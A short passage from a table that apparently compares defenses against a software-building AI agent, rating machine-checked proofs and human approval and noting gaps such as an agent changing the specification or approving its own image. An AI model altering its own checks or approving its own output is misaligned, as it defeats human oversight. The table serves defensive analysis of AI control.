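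| Machine-checked proof | Helps only if the proof covers the package | Stops whatever the specification rules out | Same, unless the agent can change the specification |
| Human approval | Helps if the reviewer questions the new package | Depends on the quality of the review | Stops the agent from approving its own image |
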